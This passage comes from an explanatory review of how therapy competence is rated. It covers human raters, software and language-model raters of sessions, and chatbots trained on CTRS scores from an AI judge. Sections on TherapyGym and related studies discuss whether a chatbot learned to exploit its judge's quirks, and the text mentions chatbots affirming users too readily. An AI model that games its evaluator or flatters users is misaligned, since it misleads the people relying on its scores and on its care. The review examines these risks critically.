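Perfect judgment would raise the score to 38.8, but a correlation of 0.35 would raise it only to 35.0, and one of 0.04 to 33.2. These correlations come from comparing different trainees, so they only roughly indicate how well a trainee can compare their own sessions. Some differences between sessions, such as running out of time, are obvious to anyone. A trainee would probably choose better with a supervisor's help.

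The 80% rule allows much less selection. If 8.9% of a therapist's sessions would pass and the therapist could identify every failure, leaving out a fifth of the sessions, all failures, would raise the pass rate to 8.9% ÷ 0.8, or about 11%. This is well below the 24.0% in the bonus group, so selection within the rules can't explain most of the increase.

### Role-plays and routine sessions

Therapists examined by role-play can't choose an easy client or a good recording, but they still know they are being tested. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites a study that found standardised role-plays comparable to sessions with real patients for assessing adherence to CBT. But in the veterinary study mentioned earlier, vets' motivational interviewing skills differed between simulated and real consultations.

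Both could be right. Whether a therapist uses the main CBT techniques may depend mostly on training, so it shows in a role-play as well as in a real session. A real client's reluctance could be harder to handle than an actor's. A difference between role-plays and routine sessions wouldn't prove that therapists were gaming the test, because real clients bring problems the script leaves out, and staff in a busy clinic may have less time to prepare.

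### Supervisors' ratings

Apart from the halo effect, supervisors have a reason to be generous, since a trainee's failure reflects partly on their teaching. Yet *Cognitive–behavioural therapy by psychiatric trainees* (Kelleher, Hayde and colleagues, 2015) found no clear sign of leniency. The study collected supervisors' reports on 52 trainees at a psychiatric hospital in Dublin over eight and a half years. The average rating was 4.6, and 3 was enough to count as competent. CTS-R ratings, available for 22 trainees, supported the supervisors' judgments.

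This is only mildly reassuring, because agreement about who passed means little when almost everyone passes. With an average of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.9, about 96% of trainees would score at least 3 if the ratings were normally distributed. The trainees also treated selected cases, so they may have looked more skilful than they would with an ordinary caseload. To measure leniency, outside raters would have to score the same sessions without knowing the supervisors' marks.

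### Do the skills last?

Skills often fade after training ends. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* describes a pilot study in which probation staff improved their interviewing skills after a two-day workshop but had not kept the gains at a three-month follow-up. Garner and colleagues cite a systematic review of workshops for addiction therapists, which found that therapists gained knowledge, confidence and some skills but typically did not keep the skills for long without further supervision or feedback.

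Some therapists never become competent. *Testing a Motivational Interviewing Implementation Intervention in Adolescent HIV Clinics* cites a review of 10 studies in health care in which workshops markedly improved trainees' interviewing skills, but not enough to make them competent. In the US National Institute of Mental Health's depression trial, therapists fell below the minimum standard of competence in 27% of sessions despite close supervision.

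In the trial of bonuses for adolescent treatment, the competence bonus used the programme's minimum standard for certification. Therapists without the bonus met that standard only 8.9% of the time, which suggests that routine work can differ greatly from the work therapists do to be certified. Missing recordings probably account for part of the shortfall, and some of the therapists may not yet have qualified.

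None of this shows that therapists were only performing for the examiner. People lose skills they don't use, and a therapist with a full caseload may drop the parts of a treatment that take the most effort. Researchers could learn more by routinely recording sessions after certification and rating a random few, without telling therapists which ones. A sharp drop in ratings right after certification would suggest that they had been performing for the examiner, while a gradual decline would look more like forgetting.

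## Can software rate sessions, and do its ratings predict outcomes?

Software can rate therapists' sessions from transcripts, but in a recent test on real sessions it agreed with experts less well than the experts agreed with each other. In large studies, machine-coded measures of what therapists do are only weakly linked to client outcomes, much like human ratings. Rating thousands of sessions makes a weak link easier to detect, but it can't show that the therapist's behaviour caused the improvement.

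### From recording to score

Automatic rating starts from a transcript. Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, describe an older system, built by Flemotomos and others, that produces one. It finds the speech in a recording, separates the two voices, transcribes them, works out which speaker is the therapist, and divides the talk into short statements. The word error rate was about 30%, or roughly three wrong, missing or added words for every ten spoken.

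The next step in most older systems was a trained classifier, a program that learns to label statements from examples coded by people. Flemotomos and others trained theirs on 242 sessions from six clinical trials and 50 from a university counselling centre. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of true cases the program finds with the share of its labels that are right. F1 was 0.83 for open questions and 0.61 for reflections, even after Zhang and colleagues merged simple and complex reflections, which human coders also tend to confuse. *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* traces earlier methods, from counts of short word sequences to neural networks that use more of the context. In 2022, Creed and others published a protocol for a study that would give CBT therapists in community clinics automatic feedback on their fidelity.

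Researchers can quickly set up a prompted language model for a new scale because it doesn't need coded examples, but they still need expert ratings to check its scores. *Artificial Authority* describes research by Li and others in which language models rated the alliance in 859 text-based sessions. Detailed scoring guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24%, and the best setup reached a correlation of about 0.50.

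### Sixty yes-or-no questions

*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) evaluated its rating system in simulations. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real CBT with socially withdrawn people who had schizophrenia or related conditions.

Their scale, a version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale for psychosis, has 60 yes-or-no items in ten groups of six. One item is whether the therapist and client set an agenda, and another is whether the therapist explained the reason for the homework. An item also counts as a yes if the therapist was right to leave the step out. This is fairer than the CTRS to a therapist who sensibly sets no homework, but the rater then has to judge whether skipping it was sensible.

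Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the 318 sessions, and both of them rated ten of those. Pillai and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.71 between the two experts and 0.46 between the experts and the software in the arrangement the researchers preferred. As a hypothetical example, if every rater marked 80% of the items "yes", the two experts would disagree on about six of the 60 items in a session, and the software and an expert would disagree on about ten.

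The researchers compared three language models, five ways of grouping the items and three scoring procedures. In the first procedure, the model scored the items and then explained its scores. In the second, it extracted quotations from the transcript and assessed them before scoring. In the third, it extracted evidence and scored, another copy of the model critiqued its answers, and it then revised them. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true yeses and the share of true noes that the model marked correctly, so guessing would score about 0.50.

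| Model and grouping | Score first | Evidence first | Evidence first, then critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, all 60 items at once | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, six items at a time | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma4-26B, all 60 items at once | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemma4-26B, six items at a time | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Extracting evidence first helped both models, though it helped the smaller one little when that model had to score all 60 items at once. Splitting up the items helped the smaller model a lot, but the larger one did best when it scored the whole scale together, with a kappa of 0.50, slightly higher than the smaller model's. Pillai and colleagues still preferred the smaller model because it answered yes at almost exactly the right rate overall, while the larger one was too lenient in every setup.

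The 0.72 is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of 45 combinations using the same 30 sessions they used to calculate the score. That combination scored 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 in three runs, so the result is at least fairly stable.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the skill. It was 0.87 for social skills training, where the therapist either runs a role-play or doesn't, and 0.71 for homework. It was close to chance for guided discovery (0.55), feedback (0.54) and collaboration (0.53). The two practitioners in *TherapyGym* also agreed least on guided discovery, but they agreed quite well on feedback, so the skills the software rated poorly aren't simply the ones people find hard to rate.

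For a few items, the software had almost no relevant evidence. One item is about whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, but the software had no audio. Another is about whether the therapist spoke without frequent hesitations, but the researchers had removed every "um" and "er" from the transcripts.

### Agreement, known groups and outcomes

Researchers commonly validate a rating by checking whether it agrees with experts, separates groups known to differ, or predicts which clients get better.

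Pillai and colleagues tested whether the software's scores differed between two known treatments. They used 102 sessions from a separate trial in which one therapist gave CBT to 13 people and supportive contact to nine others. The CBT sessions had higher average scores on all five specific CBT skills, and the difference was significant for all but guided discovery. In the original study, the software's average score for social skills training was 1.3 out of 6 in weeks 1 to 6 and 3.2 in weeks 7 and 8, when the manual calls for that training.

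These results suggest that the software can detect whether the main parts of a treatment took place. That would be useful as a manipulation check, which few trials have done properly, partly because listening to sessions takes so long. But this is an easy test, and a program that searched for the words "homework" and "role-play" might pass it without being able to distinguish good CBT from mediocre CBT.

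The test also used no symptom scores, so the software would have passed even if the people who received supportive contact had improved just as much as those who received CBT.

In their introduction, Pillai and colleagues call adherence "one of the strongest predictors of positive patient outcomes" and cite three general works on evidence-based practice. The claim isn't supported by the meta-analyses, which found average correlations between adherence and outcome of 0.02 to 0.10. When experts' own scores barely predict outcomes, the software's agreement with experts is weak evidence that its scores track benefit to patients.

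A bit of mathematics shows how weak. If the software's scores correlate with experts' scores at a, and experts' scores correlate with outcomes at r, then the software's correlation with outcomes must lie in the range

a × r ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − r²))

Suppose the software's ratings correlate with experts' at a = 0.8, which would be excellent, and experts' competence ratings correlate with outcomes at r = 0.17, the pooled figure. The correlation between the software's ratings and outcomes could then be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.73, though the extremes are far-fetched. If the software predicts outcomes only through what it shares with the experts, the correlation would be 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.14. It could be higher if the software picks up something useful that experts miss, or lower if it happens to overrate therapists whose clients do badly, and only outcome data can show what it actually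 is.

### Do machine ratings predict who improves?

An early large study, by Ewbank and others (2020), came from Ieso, a company that provides CBT by typed messages for the British health service. The sessions were already text, so there were no transcription errors. The researchers had a program sort what therapists typed into 24 categories, such as greetings and setting goals, and counted the words in each. According to Medical Device Network, they analysed the records of over 14,000 patients, 63.4% of whom reliably improved.

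Patients whose therapists wrote more about change methods, the cognitive and behavioural techniques of CBT, had 1.11 times the odds of improving. If that is the effect of one standard deviation more, it would raise the improvement rate from 63.4% to about 65.8% and correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.06, the same as Power and colleagues' pooled average for adherence. This similarity makes sense because a count of words about techniques is closer to adherence than to competence. More talk unrelated to therapy was associated with lower odds of improvement, as the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes* also notes.

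Hitchcock, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *A deep learning quantification of patient specificity*, later analysed 353,614 Ieso sessions with 65,030 patients. Their program mainly scored how specific and concrete the patients' replies were. Depression at the end of treatment was lower when patients had been more specific in some parts of therapy, but by at most 0.08 points on the 27-point PHQ-9 for each standard deviation of specificity. Scores were 0.05 points lower when therapists asked for specific examples more often. Both results were highly statistically significant, as almost any difference would be with 65,000 patients. Hitchcock and colleagues argue that small effects can add up across many people, which is fair if the effects are causal, but 0.05 points is far too small for any one patient to notice.

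The study by Zhang and colleagues is smaller, with 2,974 sessions, 610 clients and 48 therapists, but it separates differences between therapists from differences within a therapist's caseload. Clients of therapists who used more open questions or reflections finished slightly less distressed, after adjustment for initial distress. The standardised effects were 0.08 and 0.09, and both 95% intervals only just excluded zero. When a therapist used more of either with one client than with the others, that client did no better. We might expect this if therapists who are good at exploring a problem get better results, while individual clients need different amounts of questioning.

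The program's empathy scores did not predict outcomes, perhaps because they varied too little, with an average of 3.86 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The program came within one point of the human rating 85% of the time, but giving every session a 4 would also come within one point whenever the human rating was 3, 4 or 5. The analysis wasn't registered in advance, and four of the eight researchers hold stakes in Lyssn, a company that makes this kind of software, so the results for questions and reflections need replication.

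*Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest recent result, though it concerns patients rather than therapists. A language model rated how engaged 155 German patients were, for example in doing their homework, across 1,131 sessions. More engaged patients had fewer symptoms at session 25, with a correlation of −0.30. But the researchers had chosen the scale's eight items from a pool of 120 partly because they correlated with symptoms. When they tested the items on patients they hadn't used to choose them, the correlation was −0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to −0.01. The scores could help a therapist notice that a patient is losing interest, but they don't measure the therapist's performance, and they may reflect how ill or hopeful the patient was from the start.

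Machine-coded content predicts clients' satisfaction much better than their improvement. *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* reports that the best combination of the coded features correlated 0.46 with satisfaction, 0.43 with engagement and 0.13 with change in depression. Those features therefore explain about 21% of the variance in satisfaction but less than 2% of the variance in depression change, so software tuned to predict satisfaction could be a poor guide to which clients recover.

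Other large studies measure only what happens during sessions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, used language models to rate 1,573 sessions and examined how therapists' behaviour related to what clients disclosed and the emotion they expressed. This may help explain how therapy works, but clients who open up in a session may be no less depressed a month later.

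### What more data can fix

Software increases statistical power by allowing larger samples. The standard error of a small correlation is roughly 1 ÷ √n when clients are independent, so it is 0.11 for the 85 patients in the Stockholm study and 0.004 for 65,030. Power also depends on the number of therapists, and software makes it practical to include hundreds.

Software can also rate every session a therapist records, so a service would not have to judge the therapist on one unusually good or bad session, or on the recording they chose to submit. Random errors largely cancel over many sessions, which means even a mediocre rater can give a usable average.

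Systematic errors don't cancel out over many sessions. If the software transcribes a therapist's accent badly and misses half of her reflections, it will keep missing them in later sessions. Changing the software can also change the findings. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* reports that a large language model reproduced an earlier link between outcomes and distanced language, in which clients step back from their own experience. A smaller model gave inconsistent results on the same kind of text.

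More data also does little to reduce clients' influence on the scores. In the Ieso data, patients who gave more specific answers about suicide risk had worse depression at the end of treatment, probably because patients in more danger had more to tell. This was the largest effect of specificity. A service would not discourage detailed answers because of this result, but a less obvious one of the same kind could easily mislead it. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that therapists got lower empathy scores with clients who were more distressed at the start.

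Researchers still need randomized trials to find out whether better scores help clients, and software ratings would make those trials much easier to run. If competence causes the whole pooled correlation of 0.17, a trial of competence feedback like the one in Mainz would need about 2,200 patients. If therapists got feedback on five sessions for each patient in one arm, experts would have to rate 5,500 sessions. Eberhardt and colleagues applied all 120 of their candidate items to 1,131 sessions in about 60 hours on a single computer.

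Pillai and colleagues have already built software that gives feedback by turning a therapist's three weakest skills into suggestions for the next session. Three mental health experts gave the suggestions an average of 4.6 out of 5 for being concrete. Pillai and colleagues didn't test whether therapists who receive the suggestions improve, or whether their clients do. They also warn against using the scores for certification or performance reviews without human review, which is sensible because the software's ratings of guided discovery are close to chance.

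## What happened when therapy scales were used to judge and train chatbots?

Chatbots trained to score higher on the CTRS did score much higher, and clinicians who rated their conversations also saw a large improvement. But the clients were simulated, and none of the studies described here reports whether users of higher-scoring chatbots recover more. Some comparisons with human therapists favored chatbots, and others favored the therapists.

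### How TherapyGym trains a chatbot

Huang and colleagues began with 106 written patient profiles, each describing a patient's core beliefs (such as being worthless), current problem and usual ways of coping. They used software to expand the set to 13,093 profiles. A language model played each patient, with instructions to be hesitant and to reveal deeper concerns gradually. The researchers told the chatbot only that it was a professional CBT therapist helping people online, and that it should be colloquial and concise. Each conversation had ten messages, five from each side, which the researchers likened to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

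To check the simulated patients, a person matched each of 40 conversations to one of ten profiles and got all 40 right. So the simulated patients stay in character, but few real clients would make their core beliefs that obvious in five messages.

The judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model. To check the judge's scores, the two CBT practitioners, who co-authored the study, rated 116 conversations. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the practitioners' averaged 0.56 over nine CTRS items, ranging from 0.30 for agenda to 0.67 for collaboration and for strategy. On the same items, the practitioners' scores correlated with each other at about 0.61, so the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

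The researchers excluded two items from the reward, guided discovery and application of CBT techniques, because the practitioners agreed too little when rating them. This is reasonable, since a noisy reward is hard to learn from, but it removed two of the skills most central to CBT. The decision was also based on only 23 conversations rated by both practitioners. For guided discovery, the 95% interval for their agreement ran from −0.22 to 0.68, so their true agreement might be quite good.

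The reward for a conversation is

reward = sum of (item score ÷ 6) over nine items − 0.1 × number of unsafe behaviours

The judge looks for four unsafe behaviours: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a serious problem with everyday functioning.

As written, the formula adds up the nine scores, so one extra point on a single item raises the reward by 0.17, more than mishandling a crisis lowers it. The researchers probably used the average of the nine scores instead, as one of their captions suggests. They also report that a penalty of 0.2 often made the reward negative early in training. That would be unlikely with the sum, because the untrained chatbot's nine scores add up to about 1.4 and four penalties of 0.2 would subtract only 0.8. If the reward uses the average, one unsafe behaviour lowers it as much as losing five or six points on the scale, which is a much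 more sensible balance.

The judge is better at catching unsafe behaviour than at recognising safe behaviour. The practitioners found 26 conversations in which the therapist model failed to address a risk of harm. The judge caught 21 of them, but also flagged 31 conversations that the practitioners considered acceptable. Huang and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm.

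They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes). It held four conversations with each simulated patient, 17,920 in all. The whole run took less than four and a half hours and would cost about $700 at public prices, mostly for the judge.

### What the training changed

The two practitioners then rated 20 conversations from each version of the chatbot without knowing which version produced each one. Scores here are fractions of the maximum, so 0.50 means 3 points out of 6.

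| CTRS item | Practitioners, before | Practitioners, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Pacing | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Focusing on key thoughts or behaviours | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
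| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

An average of 0.57 is about 3.4 points per item, just under the 3.6 that a human therapist needs to reach the conventional pass mark. The judge's averages are very close to the practitioners', but their scores on individual items differ more. The judge scored the untrained chatbot much higher than the practitioners did on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, and scored the trained one lower on homework.

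The untrained chatbot mostly offered comfort. It told one patient, "It sounds like you're carrying a lot of emotional weight." The trained version was recognisably closer to CBT. It pointed out a pattern of assuming the worst and suggested a small experiment in trusting people, such as writing down one observation a day.

One example is less convincing. The researchers quote the trained chatbot as saying, "Let me try to break this down and offer some perspective and support," to illustrate how it checks what the patient wants from the session, but here the chatbot announces a plan without asking the patient anything. The example was not one of the scored results, but it shows how easily readers who are looking for a skill can think they have found it.

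Safety also improved. According to the practitioners, the untrained chatbot failed to address a crisis in 50% of conversations and the trained one in 20%. Failures to address problems with everyday functioning fell from 80% to 40%, but failures to address abuse stayed at 20%. A human therapist who mishandled a crisis in 20% of conversations would not be allowed to practise, whatever their CTRS score.

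The improvement in safety seems to depend on the penalty. When the researchers trained another version on the CTRS items alone, the judge's average skill score still rose from 0.16 to 0.53, but the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 0.43. That rate was 0.38 before any training and 0.13 with the penalty. The rise from 0.38 to 0.43 could easily be chance, but a chatbot's CTRS score can more than triple without any sign that it handles a crisis better. A service that chose between chatbots on their CTRS scores would have to check safety separately.

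### Was the score inflated?

A chatbot trained on one judge's scores might learn to exploit that judge's quirks. Huang and colleagues checked for this by changing the judge, the rater or the simulated patient.

| Check | Conversations per version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge used in training | 30 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| A different judge, o3-mini | 30 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| A different judge, DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
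| One clinician from outside the team | 10 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| A new patient simulator, Consistent MI | 20 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| A new patient simulator, SimPatient | 20 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The trained version scored far higher every time. But the scores themselves depend heavily on the judge. For the same conversations, o3-mini gave the untrained chatbot more than twice the score the training judge did, so a CTRS score from one judge can't be compared with a score from another.

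The researchers also tested whether simply adding CBT jargon would raise the score. In 320 conversations, they rewrote two or three of the therapist's replies to include CBT terms without improving the content. The average number of terms rose from 1.9 to 6.4, but the score barely changed, from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the replies longer didn't raise it either.

With the new simulators, the two items left out of the reward also improved. Guided discovery rose from 0.09 to 0.71 with one simulator and from 0.04 to 0.73 with the other. The chatbot may have learned CBT more broadly than the reward required. But the judge scores all 11 items at once, so a halo effect could also have raised the scores for those two.

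These checks are good evidence that the chatbot did not simply learn to exploit one judge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't rule out subtler ways of exploiting the judge, or show that the chatbot is clinically effective or improves symptoms.

All the checks also use the CTRS, so changing the rater can't expose a flaw in the scale. A second judge and an outside clinician may both give a chatbot credit for requesting feedback by rote.

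### Why did the chatbot outscore human counsellors?

Huang and colleagues also ran their judge on 133 sessions led by human counsellors, taken from the public AnnoMI collection. The collection's creators had labelled 110 of the sessions high quality and 23 low quality. The judge's average score was 0.41 for the high-quality sessions and 0.13 for the low-quality ones, and its scores separated the two groups on every item. This is a fairly easy known-groups test, like the one for the software that rated CBT for psychosis.

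The good human sessions scored surprisingly low. They would get 27 out of 66 on the CTRS total, where the conventional pass mark is 40. In a separate comparison, the trained chatbot averaged 0.61 across all 11 items, equivalent to about 40 points.

| CTRS item | Good human sessions | Untrained chatbot | Trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Feedback | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
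| Understanding | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Collaboration | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Pacing | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Guided discovery | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Focusing on key thoughts or behaviours | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Strategy for change | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Application of techniques | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Homework | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

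The human counsellors' scores and the chatbot's are not directly comparable. The counsellors were doing motivational interviewing, which doesn't call for a CBT agenda or CBT homework, but they lost marks for leaving these out. They were also talking to real people, who interrupt and wander off the subject, while the chatbot was talking to a simulated patient that answered in a few tidy sentences. Only the chatbot had been trained to raise its scores from this judge.

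The difference in treatment can't easily explain the whole gap. The trained chatbot averaged 0.56 on the five items specific to CBT, compared with 0.33 for the human sessions, but it also scored higher on the six general items, which include understanding and collaboration, by 0.65 to 0.48.

The training cannot be the whole explanation either. In another test, with ten patient files, the same judge gave six general-purpose models scores between 0.61 and 0.83, although nobody had trained them on its scores. These models may be better counsellors than the people in AnnoMI, or the judge may give high marks to the fluent, orderly text that language models write.

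Another training method that Huang and colleagues tried points towards the second explanation. When they trained the chatbot to imitate human therapists' replies in transcripts of CBT sessions, its score fell from 0.20 to 0.14, and its mark for interpersonal effectiveness fell from 0.61 to 0.32. Imitating one reply at a time is a crude way to learn therapy, so the result may reflect poor training. But it would also make sense if good therapists often say short, plain things that look unimpressive in a ten-message transcript.

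By contrast, rewriting the chatbot's instructions, with no other training, raised its score from 0.20 to 0.47. The software that rewrote them used feedback from the judge's CTRS scores. So telling the chatbot what to do could produce a large part of the eventual gain. The original version scored low partly because nobody had asked it to set an agenda or assign homework.

For these reasons, the gap between 0.61 and 0.41 is poor evidence that the chatbot would help people more. Motivational interviewing seems to work, so a session can help a client and still score badly on the CTRS.

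### Direct comparisons with human therapists

A fairer comparison would have the same raters score people and chatbots doing the same job, as Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) did in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. They tested the Limbic Layer, software that adds clinical reasoning to a general-purpose language model. The figures here come from a summary of the study by Limbic, which makes the software and has a commercial interest in the result.

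The researchers randomly assigned 227 participants to a live session with a standalone language model, the same model with the Limbic Layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Then 22 expert clinicians scored anonymised transcripts on the CTRS. The models with the Limbic Layer scored 43% higher on average than the standalone models, and higher than the human therapists on every dimension. Limbic also reports that 74.3% of sessions with its AI were rated above the top 10% of human sessions.

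The participants, however, gave the AI and the human therapists statistically indistinguishable scores, according to the summary. If most of the AI sessions were better than nearly all the human ones, we might expect the people in them to notice. Participants may be poor judges of therapy, or may rate nearly everyone highly. But the clinicians may also have been crediting things that look good in a transcript and make little difference to the person in the conversation. Some clinicians may also have guessed which sessions were which, because removing names from a transcript doesn't hide how a chatbot writes.

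*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, a study from Aarhus University in Denmark, had a less favorable result for a different chatbot. It compared the chatbot's CTRS scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies. Sixty-five students with problems such as worrying or fear of giving presentations each had a 30-minute typed session with the chatbot. A second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot when it was time to move to the next phase. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts.

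The chatbot reached the pass mark of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1 points, against 40.3 for the human therapists, as Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports. That difference of about 0.3 standard deviations was statistically significant, but it depended heavily on which human studies the researchers used:

| Human studies used for comparison | Number of studies | Chatbot compared with humans |
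|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.30 SD lower |
| High methodological quality | 6 | 0.08 SD lower (not significant) |
| Medium methodological quality | 5 | 0.52 SD higher |

Human therapists must have scored much higher in the remaining six studies to bring the overall result down to −0.30. If those were the weakest studies, generous raters could partly explain those scores. How the chatbot compares with human therapists therefore depends as much on who rated the humans as on how the chatbot performed.

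The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on techniques specific to CBT. It had trouble identifying key beliefs, guiding people to their own conclusions and adapting its strategy to the individual. The trouble adapting is a serious weakness if clients need different amounts of a technique.

Dolan describes several weaknesses in the comparison. The raters knew they were scoring a chatbot. They worked from text, although the scale was designed for recordings. The students had only mild or moderate problems, which may be easier to treat than those in the human studies. The lead researcher, Arthur Bran Herbener, adds that new measures may be needed for faults typical of language models, such as affirming users too readily. A therapist who never challenges a client may seem warm and collaborative, and a rater could credit that on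 the general items.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Bedi, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) also found that human therapists did better than language models. The researchers took 17 role-played CBT sessions by licensed therapists from YouTube and had five language models write what the therapist should say next at each point. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the results on six CTRS items. The therapists averaged 3.6 out of 6, and the best model averaged 3.2. The therapists scored highest on every item except guided discovery, where two models scored 3.9 and the therapists scored 3.4. Giving the models passages from CBT tutorials mostly lowered their scores.

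This test was hard on the models because the client was always answering the human therapist, so a model could never follow up on the answer to its own question. A language-model judge scored the people higher when they were doing CBT and the models had to fit into their conversation, which casts some doubt on the idea that such judges simply dislike the way people talk.

### Filtering the training data by score

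Other developers use the CTRS to choose training examples rather than as a reward. For *CCD-CBT*, a Chinese-language project, GPT-4o wrote whole conversations between a therapist and a client, and a language model scored them on six CTRS items. The researchers discarded conversations that averaged below 4 and trained a smaller model on the rest.

The filter passed 98% of the conversations. By comparison, human CBT trainees in England averaged close to their pass mark, even on recordings they had submitted themselves. Either GPT-4o writes consistently good therapy for clients it has made up, or the model that scored the conversations was lenient.

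The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the model that wrote the training data, score the finished chatbot and five others on the same items. Their chatbot had the highest average, 4.7. They also tried to measure how clients' feelings changed, but the clients were simulated. GPT-4o-mini inferred each client's mood before the session from the client's profile and the mood afterwards from the conversation, so this is another rating of the transcript, not a measure of outcome.

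Even within the simulation, CTRS scores did not always match changes in mood. The chatbot with the highest CTRS scores also produced the largest estimated rise in positive feelings. But Camel, another chatbot, ranked third of six on the CTRS and narrowly last for change in positive feelings. Six chatbots are too few to show much about how closely the two measures are linked.

In *DMT-CBT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to treatments of six simulated sessions, in which the chatbot can follow up on last week's homework. They removed the roughly 4% of sessions that scored 3 or less on any CTRS item. Two licensed experts checked 100 of the sessions against the quality criteria, with only moderate agreement (average kappa 0.46).

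Of six chatbots, the one that Liu and colleagues trained scored highest on all six CTRS items. A language model also rated the alliance, and the same chatbot ranked first for agreement on goals but fourth for the bond with the client. In human therapy, the alliance predicts outcomes better on average than competence ratings do.

The quality of a chatbot trained on a judge's scores is limited by how well the judge recognises good replies. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges recognise good CBT replies over a treatment of six sessions. In each of nearly 7,000 pairs, one reply was the counsellor's original and the other contained a subtle fault that a language model had deliberately added. The faults came from research on what clients dislike about therapy, such as a therapist who doesn't listen or who devalues them. Three licensed practitioners checked 200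 pairs and chose the original in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

The judges were much less dependable, and Zhou and colleagues report significant limitations in their consistency and robustness. Basing the faults on clients' complaints is better than asking experts what good therapy looks like. But the test still treats the counsellor's reply as the right answer, and some of the counsellors were simulated. A judge could therefore do well on it without being able to identify which replies help people recover.

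### Do users of higher-scoring chatbots get better?

Limbic's data come closest to an answer. Besides the trial, Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 people who used the company's app. Some were members of the public in North America, and others were patients in the English talking therapies service who were also being treated by a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the Limbic Layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

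These recovery rates are for different levels of exposure to the software, not different CTRS scores. The summary reports that people with more exposure also had conversations of higher clinical quality. That doesn't establish that people whose conversations scored higher recovered more often, because recovery and conversation quality can each rise with exposure without being positively correlated with each other.

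The link with exposure may not be causal either, because nobody assigned users to different amounts of it. The Limbic Layer does little during open conversation and most during structured sessions, so people who did more structured work got more exposure. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes Limbic's app as offering both open chat and guided sessions in which users explore a problem step by step. Someone with the energy and motivation to complete guided sessions may well be more likely to recover anyway. This is the same problem as with clients who make their therapists look good, and a difference of 19 percentage points is large enough to suggest that it matters here. For the English patients, the recoveries may also be due to the human therapist.

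The company may already have the data for a better test. Researchers could check whether users whose conversations scored higher on the CTRS were more likely to recover, after adjusting for how much they used the app and how ill they were at the start. Even if only 2,200 of the 8,920 users had both a rated conversation and symptom scores, the analysis would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06. This would still only show a correlation, but it would directly parallel the studies of human therapists.

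Some trials measure users' symptoms instead of rating the chatbot on a therapy scale. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist at Dartmouth, and Nicholas Jacobson have been developing a therapy chatbot called Therabot since 2019, according to SFGate's *An unexpected antidote to a growing mental health crisis* (2026). Heinz and others published a randomised trial of it in 2025, which Huang and colleagues cite as showing significant improvements in depression and anxiety. Huang and colleagues also cite a two-week trial from 2017 in which students who used Woebot, an older chatbot that isn't built on a large language model, had less depression afterwards than students who received educational material.

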